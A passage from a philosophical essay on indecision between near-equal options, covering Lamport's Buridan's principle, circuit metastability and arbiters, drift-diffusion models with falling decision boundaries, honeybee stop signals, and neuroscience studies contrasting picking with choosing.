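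Commitment can therefore settle gaps, but ties still have to be settled by picking. Elson would regard this as a minor limitation of the account, since he doubts that anyone can find two options that are each better in some respects yet exactly equal overall. Raz's account applies more widely, because both cans are eligible and the shopper's will can take either. But when nothing about the cans engages her will, it is hard to say how this differs from picking.

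Deadlines are a problem even where there is a gap. Elson notes that someone who has to choose right now may pick arbitrarily and think it over later. He considers the idea that pressure helps people focus and discover which option they want more, but says it doesn't match his own experience. He often just takes one option and can see afterwards that the other would have suited him equally well.

Committing itself need not be slow. Chang says that people can undo a commitment a moment after making it, and nothing in her account rules out making one just as quickly. Finding out what one is prepared to stand behind takes time, so people who did that long ago have an advantage under a deadline. A mother who committed herself to her children years before can turn down a posting abroad on the spot, even if an outsider would consider the options on a par.

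The student has no such commitment. If he hasn't decided by morning, he can say yes to the Free French because the recruiter is waiting, and commit to the fight once he is on his way. That commitment would give him a new reason to carry on, but he wouldn't have had that reason when he said yes. By Chang's standard he would have drifted into the army, even if he served wholeheartedly afterwards.

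## Whether any agent can be sure of deciding in time

Sartre's student could also miss his deadline because he is still undecided when the recruiter leaves. The positions described so far mostly assume that an agent can take one of two options when it needs to. In *Buridan's Principle*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2012) argues that no agent can be certain of this. He argues that if an agent must settle on one of several separate outcomes, and its situation can vary by amounts as small as you like, then no time limit is long enough to guarantee that it will settle. Lamport wrote the paper in 1984, but *Science* rejected it, and it was not published until 2012. According to his note on the paper's history, one reviewer thought it was of major philosophical importance and another thought it might be an elaborate joke.

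### Why some starting points leave the donkey stuck

Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1 on a line and the donkey starts at one of them or somewhere between. If it starts at a bale, it stays there. The argument's main assumption is *continuity*, meaning that a small enough change in the starting point makes only a small difference to where the donkey is at any given later time.

The donkey's position after a week varies continuously with its starting point. It is 0 if the donkey starts at 0 and 1 if it starts at 1, so some starting point in between must leave the donkey halfway between the bales after a week, just as a thermometer that reads 10 degrees at dawn and 20 at noon must read 15 at some moment. Starting points very close to that one also leave the donkey near the middle, so there is a small range of them. The same reasoning applies to a limit of a year, by which time a donkey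 still between the bales would have starved.

The argument holds even if the donkey isn't indifferent and the bad starting points aren't in the middle. A donkey that prefers the left bale will set off left from the midpoint without trouble. But if it would still go right when the right bale is close enough, it will get stuck if it starts at some point between the midpoint and the right bale, where the two attractions balance.

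The range of starting points from which the donkey fails to reach a bale in time may be extremely narrow. Suppose there is a bale 8 metres to each side of the balance point, and the donkey's distance from that point doubles every second. A donkey that starts a metre from the balance point reaches a bale in 3 seconds, and one that starts a millimetre away takes about 13.

| Time limit | How close to the balance point the donkey must start to miss it |
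|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 8 millimetres |
| 20 seconds | 8 thousandths of a millimetre |
| 30 seconds | 8 millionths of a millimetre |
| 60 seconds | Less than a hundredth of the width of a proton |

A donkey takes days to starve, so the chance of its starting at a point from which it would starve before deciding is negligible. Lamport gives this as the reason we don't find many donkeys dead from indecision.

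### The driver at the railway crossing

Lamport imagines a driver who stops at an unguarded railway crossing and goes on when it is safe. Suppose a train reaches the crossing at noon. If the driver arrives at ten to twelve, she is well past the tracks by noon, and if she arrives just after noon, she is still on the near side when the train comes. Her position at noon varies continuously with her arrival time, so for some arrival times in between, the train comes while she is on the tracks.

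A driver who hesitates at the stop line is safe if she keeps hesitating until the train has passed. But between the arrival times for which she stays put and those for which she gets across, there must be some for which she sets off too late, or sets off and then brakes. Lamport describes a driver in this position switching between the brake and the accelerator several times. He thinks a crossing gate would make such accidents rarer but couldn't rule them out, since the gate might come down on the roof of a hesitating driver's car and slow it just enough for the train to hit it.

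An agent can escape the problem by giving up either the deadline or the need for a discrete decision. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road must pass it on the left or the right. If she can't stop, she will hit the tree on some approaches. If she can stop, she can avoid hitting it by braking harder the more directly she is heading for it, but she might then sit in front of it for any length of time. Someone who can't decide between chocolate and vanilla ice cream can avoid a discrete decision by having half of each.

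The remaining solution is to do the same thing in every situation, which guarantees a decision in time, though the decision will sometimes be silly. A driver who always waits for the train to pass will wait even if it is an hour away.

### Circuits that hang between 0 and 1

Engineers have studied the problem most closely in computers. A *flip-flop* is a circuit that stores a single 0 or 1, for instance as 0 volts or 5 volts. A computer normally changes its signals in step with a clock and reads them only after they have settled. But a signal from a keyboard or another chip can arrive while the computer is reading it. The flip-flop may then hang at a voltage in between, a state called *metastability*. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, compares this state to a golf ball resting on top of a bump, which the slightest disturbance will send down one side or the other.

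Lamport points out that it hardly matters which way such a decision goes. If a computer detects a signal one instruction later, no harm is done. But it can fail if it hasn't settled on either answer by the time it needs one, because some of its circuits may then read the in-between voltage as a 0 and others as a 1. Ginosar describes a spacecraft, which he calls J, whose power supply blew up in tests before launch because two circuits had read the same signal differently and too many units switched on at once.

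A metastable flip-flop behaves much like the donkey whose distance from the balance point keeps doubling. Any small imbalance in its voltages grows exponentially, so it usually settles very quickly, but the smaller the imbalance at the start, the longer this takes. Engineers can't know the starting imbalance, so they calculate how often, on average, the circuit will fail to settle in time:

mean time between failures = exp(t/τ) / (T · f_c · f_d)

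Here *t* is the time allowed for settling, and τ is the time it takes for the chance that the circuit is still unsettled to fall by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. A larger τ therefore means slower settling. *T* is the length of the window around each clock tick in which a change of input can make the circuit metastable. The clock ticks f_c times a second, and the input changes f_d times a second.

Suppose τ and *T* are both 50 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), the clock ticks a billion times a second, and the input changes 100 million times a second. The ticks are 1,000 picoseconds apart, so each change has a 5 per cent chance of falling in the window, and the circuit becomes metastable 5 million times a second. If it has 1 nanosecond (a billionth of a second) to settle, which is 20 times τ, it fails about once in 485 million of these cases, or once every 97 seconds.

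| Time allowed for settling | Average time between failures |
|---|---|
| 0.5 nanoseconds | 4 thousandths of a second |
| 1 nanosecond | 97 seconds |
| 1.5 nanoseconds | 25 days |
| 2 nanoseconds | 1,500 years |
| 3 nanoseconds | 700 billion years |

The risk that a circuit won't decide in time shrinks exponentially as the time allowed increases, but it never reaches zero. Waiting one more nanosecond turns a useless circuit into one that will almost certainly not fail in its owner's lifetime. The risk also depends heavily on τ. For a modern circuit with a τ of 10 picoseconds, Ginosar calculates 4 × 10²⁹ years between failures. In another of his examples, low voltage and high temperature raise τ to 100 picoseconds, and the circuit fails every minute or two, even though its input changes far less often than the first circuit's.

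According to Electronic Design's *Clock Domain Crossing and Synchronizers (Part 1)* (2026), chip designers still can't avoid metastability when a signal passes between parts of a chip that run on different clocks, and must estimate the probability of failure.

Lamport suggests that a computer could instead wait for as long as the decision takes. But Mendler and Stroup, in *Newtonian Arbiters Cannot be Proven Correct*, show that removing the time limit doesn't guarantee success either. They consider an *arbiter*, a circuit that decides which of two processors may use a shared connection. They assume that it behaves continuously, that requests can arrive at any time, that it eventually grants at least one of the requests that persist, and that it doesn't withdraw permission while a processor is still requesting it. Under these assumptions, some competing requests will always lead the arbiter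 to give both processors permission at once, so it reaches an outcome without choosing between them.

### Default rules and the regress of detecting a tie

Most people who hear of Lamport's principle suggest a default rule, such as "if you can't decide whether it is safe to cross, stop". Lamport answers that the driver must then make another decision, about whether she can decide. Her confidence that it is safe can vary continuously from certainty to complete doubt. Somewhere in that range is a boundary between being confident enough to go and unsure enough to stop, and near it she can hesitate over whether the rule applies.

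The same thing happens to the donkey. Suppose it follows the rule "if you are still within a metre of the midpoint after five seconds, go left". A donkey that starts exactly in the middle now goes left. But one that has drifted 99 centimetres to the right by then must turn round, while one that has drifted 101 centimetres must carry on. If the donkey's behaviour is continuous, there is a starting point between those of these two cases from which it does neither in time. The Asynchronous Research Center (2022) at Portland State University, which studies circuits without a common clock, compares the metastable state to the continental divide between rain flowing to the Pacific and rain flowing to the Gulf of Mexico. Digging could shift the divide a little but not remove it.

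Branicky (1993), in *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter*, proves a version of this impossibility for circuits. Adding a third answer, which could mean "I don't know", "flip a coin" or "call a device that detects indecision", doesn't remove the impossibility, because the arbiter must still settle on one of three separate answers.

A similar flaw affects an election proposal that Lamport mentions in his note, although he says it isn't quite an instance of his principle. In 2008 an article in *The New York Times* suggested settling very close elections by tossing a coin, to avoid lawsuits over the exact count. But if the coin decides whenever the margin is under 500 votes, the candidates can go to court over whether it was 499 or 501. The leader wins outright at 501 but has only an even chance at 499, so both candidates still have a reason to sue.

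Default rules are still useful. The shopper's rule of taking the left-hand can works well for identical cans because it moves the balance point away from the tie she faces. A driver can also use a rule to give herself more time. If she crosses only when the train is at least 30 seconds away, she will hesitate mostly when it is about 30 seconds away, which leaves her time to hesitate for a while and still get clear. But if she is willing to cross when the train is only 8 seconds away, she will hesitate when she has almost no time left.

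Engineers make use of the regress by putting a second flip-flop after the first. The second reads the first one's output a clock tick later, and it can get stuck only if that output is still changing at just that moment. Adding more flip-flops makes failure rarer, but the last one can still fail however long the chain is. In a bad case that Ginosar gives, a chain of two fails every minute or two, a chain of three about once a month, and a chain of four about once in 1,000 years.

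### Adding randomness

Lamport argues that noise can't guarantee a decision in time either, though it is often suggested as a solution. Nobody can balance a ball on a knife edge, because tiny vibrations make it fall, and he agrees that noise also makes it impossible to starve an undecided donkey on purpose. But the donkey could still starve by accident, because a vibration is as likely to keep a falling ball on the edge as to tip off a balanced one.

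Noise helps a lot if the donkey starts exactly at the balance point. Without it the donkey would stay there for ever, but a nudge of a thousandth of a millimetre gets the doubling donkey to a bale in 23 seconds. If the donkey could start anywhere, noise frees some donkeys that would have been stuck and traps others that would have got away. Kinniment (2009), in *Synchronizers, Arbiters, GALS and Metastability*, reports a 1975 result that ordinary random noise doesn't change the probability of a circuit escaping from metastability. He adds that noise matters when someone deliberately aims the input at the balance point, because it limits how accurately they can aim. Ginosar also warns engineers not to take too seriously the story that a circuit sits in the middle until some random process frees it, since the circuit was usually never exactly in the middle.

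In classical physics, noise is the effect of causes we don't know about. *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais 2017, written in 1976) therefore treats it as another input to the device, so the proof applies to the starting point and the noise together. Some combinations of the two still leave the device stuck, but nobody can predict which.

If noise is truly random and not just unknown, there may be no starting point from which the donkey is certain to decide too late. But it could still run out of time. Suppose an undecided donkey has a 90 per cent chance of setting off for good in any given second. After ten seconds, there is still a one in ten billion chance that it is undecided. More time makes that chance smaller but never zero.

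### Denying continuity

The most serious objection is to the assumption of continuity. A flip-flop always ends up at 0 or 1, and two almost identical inputs can lead to different results, so its behaviour looks discontinuous. Lamport recalls that in the 1970s it was very hard to convince people that it was continuous, and the engineers who reviewed Lamport and Palais's paper for a journal rejected it.

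A tiny change in starting position can abruptly change the final outcome, but the state at any given time changes only gradually. Suppose two donkeys start a thousandth of a millimetre on either side of the balance point between two bales. They will end up at different bales, but after ten seconds they are still only about two millimetres apart. The closer they start, the longer they stay together. Lamport and Palais turn this into a general proof. A device's entire behaviour over time depends continuously on its input, and any input can change gradually into any other. The behaviours in which the device decides by the deadline form separate groups, one for each outcome, with no gradual path between them. So as the input changes gradually from one that produces the first outcome to one that produces the second, there must be some input for which the device hasn't decided by the deadline.

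The argument depends mostly on its first step, which needs support from physics. Branicky complains that many proofs just assume it. He derives it for circuits that always respond in the same way to the same input and can amplify a signal only by a limited amount. He also notes that some reasonable mathematical models mixing discrete and continuous quantities allow a perfect arbiter. So if nature contains real jumps of the right kind, Lamport's argument fails.

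Quantum mechanics seems to provide such jumps, since an electron's spin, when measured, is always either up or down, but Lamport argues that a device relying on this could still fail to decide in time. He imagines one that sends an electron past a magnet, which deflects it into an upper or a lower detector. To get an answer by a deadline, we have to release the electron from within a limited region. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, limiting its position makes its speed uncertain, so there is a small chance that it will travel too fast for the magnet to deflect it much and will pass between the detectors. Lamport admits that this example is not a general proof. When he published the paper in 2012, he added that a later analysis of this kind of apparatus supported his conclusion.

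A more useful exception in practice is that the argument needs a continuous range of inputs, which many decisions don't have. A computer program that compares two stored whole numbers, and takes the first option if they are equal, finishes in a fixed number of steps. No difference lies between 0 and 1, so the program never faces a borderline case of a tie. Kinniment contrasts such comparisons, which take a limited time, with comparisons of continuous quantities such as arrival times, which can take for ever. But if the whole numbers come from weighing two bales of hay, something has to round the weights first, and a weight on the border between two numbers brings back the original problem.

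Lamport points out that no experiment could show that a decision takes unlimited time, because even if a circuit sometimes takes more than a week to decide, it might always decide within a year. He concludes from the principle that, in practice, decisions will occasionally take much longer than expected. He reports that a test circuit designed to find the balance point can make an arbiter hang for milliseconds when it normally decides within a microsecond.

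### What follows for people

Some philosophers have extended the principle to human indecision. They argue that people who are walking, listening or answering interview questions also have to settle on one of several separate responses to a situation that varies continuously. If so, no one is guaranteed to decide in time. They think we should therefore judge acting and failing to act differently. Someone who pulls a child out of the road must have managed to decide, but a bystander may still have been trying to decide when the time ran out, and so might not be to blame even if failing to help was wrong.

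The principle gives her only a weak excuse, because it shows that she could have been stuck, not that she was or that everyone in her situation would have been. Every agent that responds continuously will miss the deadline from some starting points, but those points can differ between agents. A bystander with first-aid training might have acted at once in this case and hesitated in another. People can also be responsible for how little time they have, as a driver is if she approaches a crossing too fast.

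The principle rules out a perfect guarantee that a person will decide in time, but noise in people's brains and surroundings had probably ruled that out already. The size of the risk matters more, and the principle doesn't specify it. Engineers can measure τ for a circuit, but people hesitate for many reasons, and there may be no single equivalent number for them.

The risk of not deciding in time may not be tiny when time is short and many people face the same decision. Suppose a driver's chance of still being undecided falls by a factor of *e* every half second, and a million drivers a day see a traffic light turn yellow at the most awkward moment. If each had 5 seconds to decide, about 45 a day would run out of time. With 10 seconds, one driver would run out of time about every 16 months. Lamport suspects that some people who drive into telephone poles couldn't decide in time which side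 to pass. But investigators are unlikely to blame a cause they have never considered, and he concedes that nobody knows whether such an accident happens "once in an eon or once a year".

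## What ends deliberation between near-equal options

Psychologists often use the *drift-diffusion model*, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978, to explain how people stop hesitating between two options, such as stopping or going at a yellow light. In this model, noisy evidence about the options accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries, which triggers a decision. Researchers first used the model for judgements about sights and sounds, such as whether dots on a screen were drifting left or right, and later for choices between consumer goods.

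### Noisy evidence and two boundaries

Imagine that the donkey keeps a score that starts at 0, goes up with evidence for the left bale and goes down with evidence for the right one. The donkey sets off left if the score reaches *z* and right if it reaches −*z*. The score drifts towards the better bale at an average rate *A*, which is larger when the bales differ more in value. It also jitters at random, and *c* measures the size of the jitter.

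The donkey goes to the worse bale if jitter carries the score to the wrong boundary first. The chance of this is:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2Az/c²))

Each path that ends at the correct boundary has a mirror image that ends at the wrong one, and the drift makes the mirror image exp(2Az/c²) times less likely. Correct decisions therefore outnumber errors by that factor.

The average time to a decision is:

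mean decision time = (z/A) · tanh(Az/c²)

The score ends at *z* after a correct decision and at −*z* after an error, so its average final value is *z* · tanh(*Az*/*c*²). The score climbs by *A* per unit of time on average, so dividing that value by *A* gives the average decision time. As *A* approaches zero, this time approaches *z*²/*c*². In an exact tie, jitter alone takes the score to a boundary, and the average time is *z*²/*c*² because the average square of the score grows by *c*² per unit of time and has to reach *z*².

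With *z* and *c* both set to 1, the formulas give these results:

| Drift towards the better option | Average decision time | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 45% |
| 0 (a tie) | 1.00 | No option is worse |

The near-tie with a drift of 0.1 takes about twice as long as the clear choice at the top, and the donkey does little better than a coin toss. Without jitter it would take far longer, because the time would be *z*/*A*, which is 10 for a drift of 0.1 and 100 for a drift of 0.01, and a tie would never end. Lamport recalls finding a psychology paper whose author derived a formula that also goes to infinity at zero difference, but then drew a finite curve through the data and never mentioned the infinity.

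Noise keeps the average decision time finite, but some decisions take much longer. In a tie, about 3 per cent are still unfinished after 3 units of time, and about 0.3 per cent after 5. Consistent with Buridan's principle, the share never reaches zero.

The jitter also makes the small-improvement test harder to use. Suppose the donkey faces a tie, and extra clover then raises the drift towards the left bale from 0 to 0.1. The left bale is now better, but the donkey goes there only 55 per cent of the time. An observer would need about 400 trials to tell this from an even split with any confidence. Decision times can help, because people tend to decide faster when they prefer one option more strongly. *Time will tell* (2018) uses this to infer preferences from what people select and how long they take.

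Preferential gaps don't fit the model, because the running score puts every consideration on one scale. If Sartre's student were given a drift of zero, jitter would settle the matter, but a slightly greater contribution to the fight would then tilt the odds towards leaving. A small improvement has that effect in a tie, but it need not in a gap.

### Why the boundary should fall over time

A donkey could spend less time on near-ties by lowering its boundaries. Lowering *z* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the time a near-tie takes to a quarter and raises errors only from 45 to 48 per cent, but it raises errors in the clear choice from 2 to 12 per cent. The donkey would do best with high boundaries for clear choices and low ones for near-ties, but it doesn't know at the start which kind it is facing.

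An agent can find out whether its options are nearly equal by noticing how long it has been undecided. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, worked out when an agent should stop deliberating if it loses a constant amount of utility for each moment it spends thinking. They compared two agents, the first of which knows how much better one option is, but not which one. If this agent's score, the running balance of evidence between the options, is back near zero after a long time, the only explanation is bad luck. The agent is in the same position as when it started, so the boundary its score must reach before it stops should stay the same throughout.

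The second agent doesn't know how much the options differ, so a score near zero after a long time is evidence that they hardly differ. The agent then has little to gain by finding out which is better, so it should accept weaker and weaker evidence as time passes.

Fudenberg and colleagues have no exact formula for the second agent's boundary, but their approximation works well in simulations. One simulation sets the penalty per unit of time at 0.05 and both the noise and the agent's initial uncertainty about each option at 1. With these settings, the approximate boundary at time *t* is 10/(1 + *t*), and the agent's estimate of the difference in value is its score divided by 1 + *t*.

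| Time spent | Score at which the agent stops | Estimated difference in value at that score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 19 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

A score of 1 after one unit of time suggests a difference of 0.5, but the agent keeps deliberating because this early estimate could easily be wrong. The same score after nine units suggests a difference of only 0.1, and the agent stops.

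How long someone should deliberate depends partly on how much they expected the options to differ in value. Fudenberg and colleagues predict that people will spend longer choosing between two flats than between two lunches, even if the difference in value is the same. Flats vary more in value than lunches do, so people take longer to become convinced that two flats are nearly equal.

If the boundary falls over time, later decisions should be less accurate, because they rest on less evidence. With a drift of 2 and a jitter of 1, decisions are right 98 per cent of the time when the boundary is at 1, 88 per cent when it is at 0.5, and 60 per cent when it is at 0.1. If the boundary is constant, slow decisions about a given pair of options are as accurate as fast ones.

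Slow decisions tend to be worse in many experiments, although the opposite can happen when experimenters reward speed. This is weaker evidence for a falling boundary than it seems, because a constant boundary would also make slow decisions worse overall when a set of questions mixes easy and hard pairs. The hard pairs produce most of the slow decisions and most of the errors. Outside the laboratory, *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) examined moves in a board game and found patterns that fit a drift-diffusion model in which players are unsure how much better one move is than another.

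Even a boundary that clearly falls doesn't prove that someone is deliberating well. Fudenberg and colleagues show that any boundary is the best one under some assumption about how burdensome each minute of thought is. If each minute were less burdensome than the last, for example, the best boundary could rise. To judge whether a shopper gives up too soon, we would have to know what her time is worth to her.

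### Deliberating towards a deadline

The agents described so far are penalized for taking time but have no deadline. Frazier and Yu add one in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*. In their simulations, an agent receives observations one at a time and must say which of two hypotheses is true. Each observation has a 55 per cent chance of pointing to the true one. The penalty for waiting for an observation is a thousandth of the penalty for a wrong answer.

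If the agent knows when the deadline is, it can work out its policy backwards. When no observations are left, it should give whichever answer looks likelier, however weak the evidence. With one left, it should wait only if that observation could change its answer. If it is already 60 per cent sure, a contrary observation would still leave it 55 per cent sure, so waiting is pointless. Continuing the calculation backwards gives these thresholds:

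| Observations left before the deadline | Confidence at which the agent should answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 54.9% |
| 2 | 59.6% |
| 3 | 63.9% |

Frazier and Yu prove that the thresholds also fall, and eventually meet, for many kinds of uncertain deadline. The thresholds should fall earlier when the agent is less sure when time will run out. We should therefore expect people with a poor sense of time to answer sooner and make more mistakes.

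The proof assumes that the deadline never becomes less likely to arrive soon as the agent waits. This assumption fails if, for example, a bus will come either within a minute or in an hour, because a passenger still waiting after two minutes can think for longer. The proof also assumes that missing the deadline is at least as bad as guessing. If saying nothing is better than guessing, as it was for the psychopath's victim, the thresholds may move apart as time passes.

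The agent in the model has to answer when the thresholds meet. Buridan's principle implies that a physical agent could still take too long to tell which side of the meeting point its evidence was on.

### Whether boundaries fall in people and monkeys

An agent can accept weaker evidence without lowering its boundary. Suppose it keeps a separate tally of evidence for each option and acts when one tally reaches a boundary of 1. As time runs out, it could lower the boundary to 0.6, or keep it at 1 and add 0.4 to both tallies. In both cases, evidence of 0.6 is enough. Neuroscientists call the added amount an *urgency signal*.

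Recordings from monkeys support the second arrangement. In the lateral intraparietal area, a region of the cortex, neurons fire faster as evidence builds up for one of the options. *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP* reports that these neurons reached the same firing rate just before a decision whether the monkeys worked quickly or carefully. When the monkeys worked quickly, the activity started higher, and a signal that grew with time pushed it up further. According to *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making*, this signal raised activity for both alternatives, whatever the evidence, and rose more steeply under time pressure.

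It is less clear that people usually lower their boundary, the amount of evidence they need before choosing, as time passes. In *Revisiting the Evidence for Collapsing Boundaries and Urgency Signals in Perceptual Decision-Making*, Hawkins, Forstmann and colleagues (2015) point out that for nearly 50 years models with fixed boundaries had fitted data from dozens of tasks, including eyewitness testimony and memory. When they compared fixed and falling boundaries on data from people and monkeys, fixed boundaries did better overall, though the result seemed to vary with the task and with how much practice the subjects had.

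The *urgency-gating model* is a more radical alternative that largely does away with accumulation. The agent considers only the most recent evidence and multiplies it by a signal that rises with time. If the evidence is steady, this is hard to tell apart from accumulation. When evidence arrives at 2 units per second, an agent that adds it up has 6 after three seconds, and so does an agent that multiplies the current 2 by the number of seconds elapsed. If the evidence then switches to the other side at the same strength, the first agent needs another three seconds to get back to zero, while the second changes sides almost at once.

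Thura (2015), in *How to discriminate conclusively among different models of decision making?*, had good reason to question whether fitting curves to tasks with constant evidence can settle the dispute between evidence accumulation and urgency gating. Evans, Hawkins and colleagues (2017), in *The computations that support simple decision-making*, compared the two models again and found that the data supported accumulation. This counts against urgency gating, but an agent that accumulates evidence can still have a falling boundary, meaning that it needs less evidence to decide as time passes.

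People's thresholds do appear to fall in at least one task, which involves opening cards. In *Increased decision thresholds trigger extended information gathering across the compulsivity spectrum*, subjects uncovered yellow and blue cards one at a time until they were ready to say which colour was in the majority. The best-fitting model included an urgency signal that grew as they opened more cards, so they settled for a smaller and smaller lead. This happened even when opening more cards didn't reduce their winnings, though in that condition highly compulsive people's thresholds fell later than other people's. If this carries over to ordinary decisions, some people will stay stuck between similar options longer than others, even if they value those options in the same way.

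### Too much time on choices that hardly matter

Deliberating over near-ties is usually a poor use of time. In the examples above, suppose the better option is worth 2 more than the other in the clear choice and 0.1 more in the near-tie. Someone who tosses a coin gets the better option half the time. Deliberating over the clear choice raises her chance to 98 per cent, which gains her 0.96 on average and takes 0.48 units of time. Deliberating over the near-tie raises it only to 55 per cent, which gains her 0.005 on average and takes a whole unit. She therefore gains 400 times as much per unit of time by deliberating over the clear choice.

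People seem to spend too much time choosing between near-equal options. Krajbich, Oud and Fehr (2014), in *Benefits of Neuroeconomic Modeling*, found that people consistently spent time inefficiently on these choices. Oud and colleagues (2016), in *Irrational time allocation in decision-making*, gave subjects incentives to concentrate on problems where the best option was worth a lot more than the others. The subjects didn't respond to the incentives and spent too long on problems where the options were worth nearly the same. When the experimenters cut them off for taking too long over a decision, the subjects used their time better overall.

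Taking longer over near-ties can be rational. The ideal agent described by Fudenberg and colleagues also does it, because it has to deliberate for a while before it can tell that the options are close. In Hausfeld and Resnjanskij's (2018) model, a rational decision maker weighs the benefit of a better decision against other uses of her time, and she too may spend longer when the options differ less. Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009), in *The Allocation of Time in Decision-Making*, had already proposed that a theory of sensible time use should predict longer deliberation over closer options, and they tested the idea with 27 choices between two options.

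The effect of the cut-off is harder to reconcile with ideal behaviour. If the subjects had already been using their time as well as they could, interrupting them could only have made things worse. Plausibly, they hadn't yet learned how long was too long and learned this from the cut-off, but that would mean their own boundaries were falling too slowly. In a doctoral thesis, Bhui also tested whether people time their decisions optimally, with and without knowing how much the options differed in value, and found departures from the ideal.

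Extra time can even make people more likely to miss a deadline. *Humans utilize sensory evidence of others' intended action to make online decisions* describes two experiments in which people had to reach for a target while watching for signs of which target an opponent would go for. They more often failed to reach any target in the long trials than in the short ones, although they had plenty of time. They may have been waiting too long for a clue from the opponent. An earlier deadline might help people who wait like this, provided they still have time to act.

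### Stop signals in honeybee swarms

Honeybees solve a similar problem collectively. In spring, a queen may leave her nest with thousands of bees to start a new colony. Scouts look for nest sites, then return to the swarm and recruit other scouts with a waggle dance for the site they have found. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* explains that the colony settles on a site when enough scouts, known as a quorum, are committed to it. If two sites are equally good, each could keep half the scouts indefinitely and neither would reach the quorum.

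The bees avoid this with *stop signals*. A scout committed to one site may give a stop signal to a bee dancing for another, and a bee that receives several of them stops dancing and becomes uncommitted again. In 2012, the biologist Thomas Seeley and colleagues reported experiments on swarms choosing between two identical nest boxes. Dancing scouts received stop signals mostly from bees that had visited the other box.

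*A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* models this process. Scouts can discover a site for themselves, lose interest in it, recruit uncommitted scouts to it, or stop scouts committed to the other site. Suppose the two sites are equally good. In each unit of time, a tenth of the uncommitted scouts discover the first site, another tenth discover the second, and a tenth of the committed scouts lose interest. Each committed scout also recruits others at a rate equal to the share of scouts still uncommitted.

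Without stop signals, this swarm ends up with 46 per cent of its scouts committed to each site and 8 per cent uncommitted. If one site gets slightly ahead, each of its scouts recruits at a rate of 0.08 but loses interest at a rate of 0.1, so the lead shrinks and the deadlock returns.

Now suppose that stop signals are as effective as recruitment, so each scout's added risk of being stopped equals the other site's share of the scouts. An even split leaves a third of the scouts at each site and a third uncommitted. With more scouts available to recruit, each committed scout's recruitment rate rises to 0.33, well above the rate at which scouts lose interest. A small lead doubles about every 3 units of time, and the swarm heads towards 89 per cent of scouts at one site and 1 per cent at the other, reaching any quorum below 89 per cent on the way.

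At any moment, the stop signals remove equal numbers of scouts from each site's supporters. The scouts they release can be recruited again, and the site that is ahead has more dancers to recruit them. Once chance encounters give one site a lead, recruitment makes that lead grow.

Bees sometimes do better to stay deadlocked. *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* shows that whether a deadlock lasts depends on both the strength of the stop signals and the average quality of the sites. A swarm that has found two equally poor sites may stay undecided, which gives its scouts time to find a better one, while the same strength of signal can break the deadlock if the two sites are equally good.

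### Whether a falling boundary amounts to a goal

A falling boundary, like the goal of deciding in time, favours neither option. It helps to explain why the donkey moves when it does, and in a tie, jitter explains why it goes left rather than right.

A falling boundary needs only something that changes with time. The agent doesn't have to represent the deadline or the value of meeting it. *Spatiotemporal dynamics of random stimuli account for trial-to-trial variability in perceptual decision making* still describes the mechanism as if the agent had the goal, saying that a falling boundary captures a willingness to trade accuracy for "the chance to make a choice at all". In *Signal neutrality, scalar property, and collapsing boundaries as consequences of a learned multi-timescale strategy*, an artificial agent learned to use falling boundaries by drawing on an internal signal of elapsed time,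 although its designers had not built the boundaries in. A swarm needs even less, since no bee has to know that the swarm is deadlocked.

This doesn't show that people lack the goal of deciding. *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* points out that the boundary depends on the decision maker as well as the evidence. A shopper who remembers that her bus leaves in two minutes may require less evidence to choose a soup because she wants to decide in time to catch it.

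As with the mouldy bale, we can test whether the falling boundary serves a goal by making waiting worthwhile and seeing whether the boundary stops falling. The evidence on real agents is mixed. Monkeys adjusted their urgency signals when speed mattered more, but the people Oud and colleagues tested kept lingering over near-ties when they had good reason to move on.

The boundary also affects what the agent believes when it acts. Suppose two options are exactly tied, but the agent assumes that one must be better, with a drift of 1. If it uses a fixed boundary of 1, it will end up 88 per cent confident that it has found the better option and will think it chose for a reason, although jitter alone took it to the boundary. An agent that allows for a tie and lets its boundary fall may reach an equally arbitrary result, but it stops because it has concluded that the options hardly differ, so it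 can recognise that it is picking.

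## Whether picking and choosing differ in the brain and in their after-effects

A shopper who knows she is only picking a can might still use the same brain processes as when she chooses one for a reason. Neuroscientists have mostly looked for a difference in the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of negative voltage at the top of the head that can begin a second or more before a voluntary movement. In the 1980s, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked people to move a hand whenever they liked. They had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, so by Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's standard they were picking. Libet reported that the readiness potential began at least 300 milliseconds before they felt an urge to move. Many still took this to mean that people decide unconsciously and only think they are deciding when they feel the urge.

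### Pressing a key for charity

Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared picking and choosing in the same people. They recruited 20 subjects and analysed data from 18. The subjects first rated 50 non-profit organisations from 1 to 7 by how much they would like each to get $1,000. Then, in each of 360 trials, they saw two of the organisations side by side and pressed a key with the left or right index finger. In half of the trials, they chose which organisation could receive $1,000. In the other half, each organisation could receive $500, whichever key they pressed. Lotteries at the end determined which donations the experimenters paid.

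The trials with equal donations closely fit the definition of picking. If a subject pressed neither key within 20 seconds, which never happened, neither organisation could receive anything from that trial. She therefore had a reason to press a key, but no reason to press the left one rather than the right.

| Trials | Average time to press | Presses for the organisation rated higher |
|---|---|---|
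| $1,000 to one, ratings at least 4 points apart | 2.13 seconds | 99% |
| $1,000 to one, ratings 1 point apart | 2.52 seconds | 83% |
| $500 to each, ratings at least 4 points apart | 0.98 seconds | 54% |
| $500 to each, ratings 1 point apart | 1.00 seconds | 49% |

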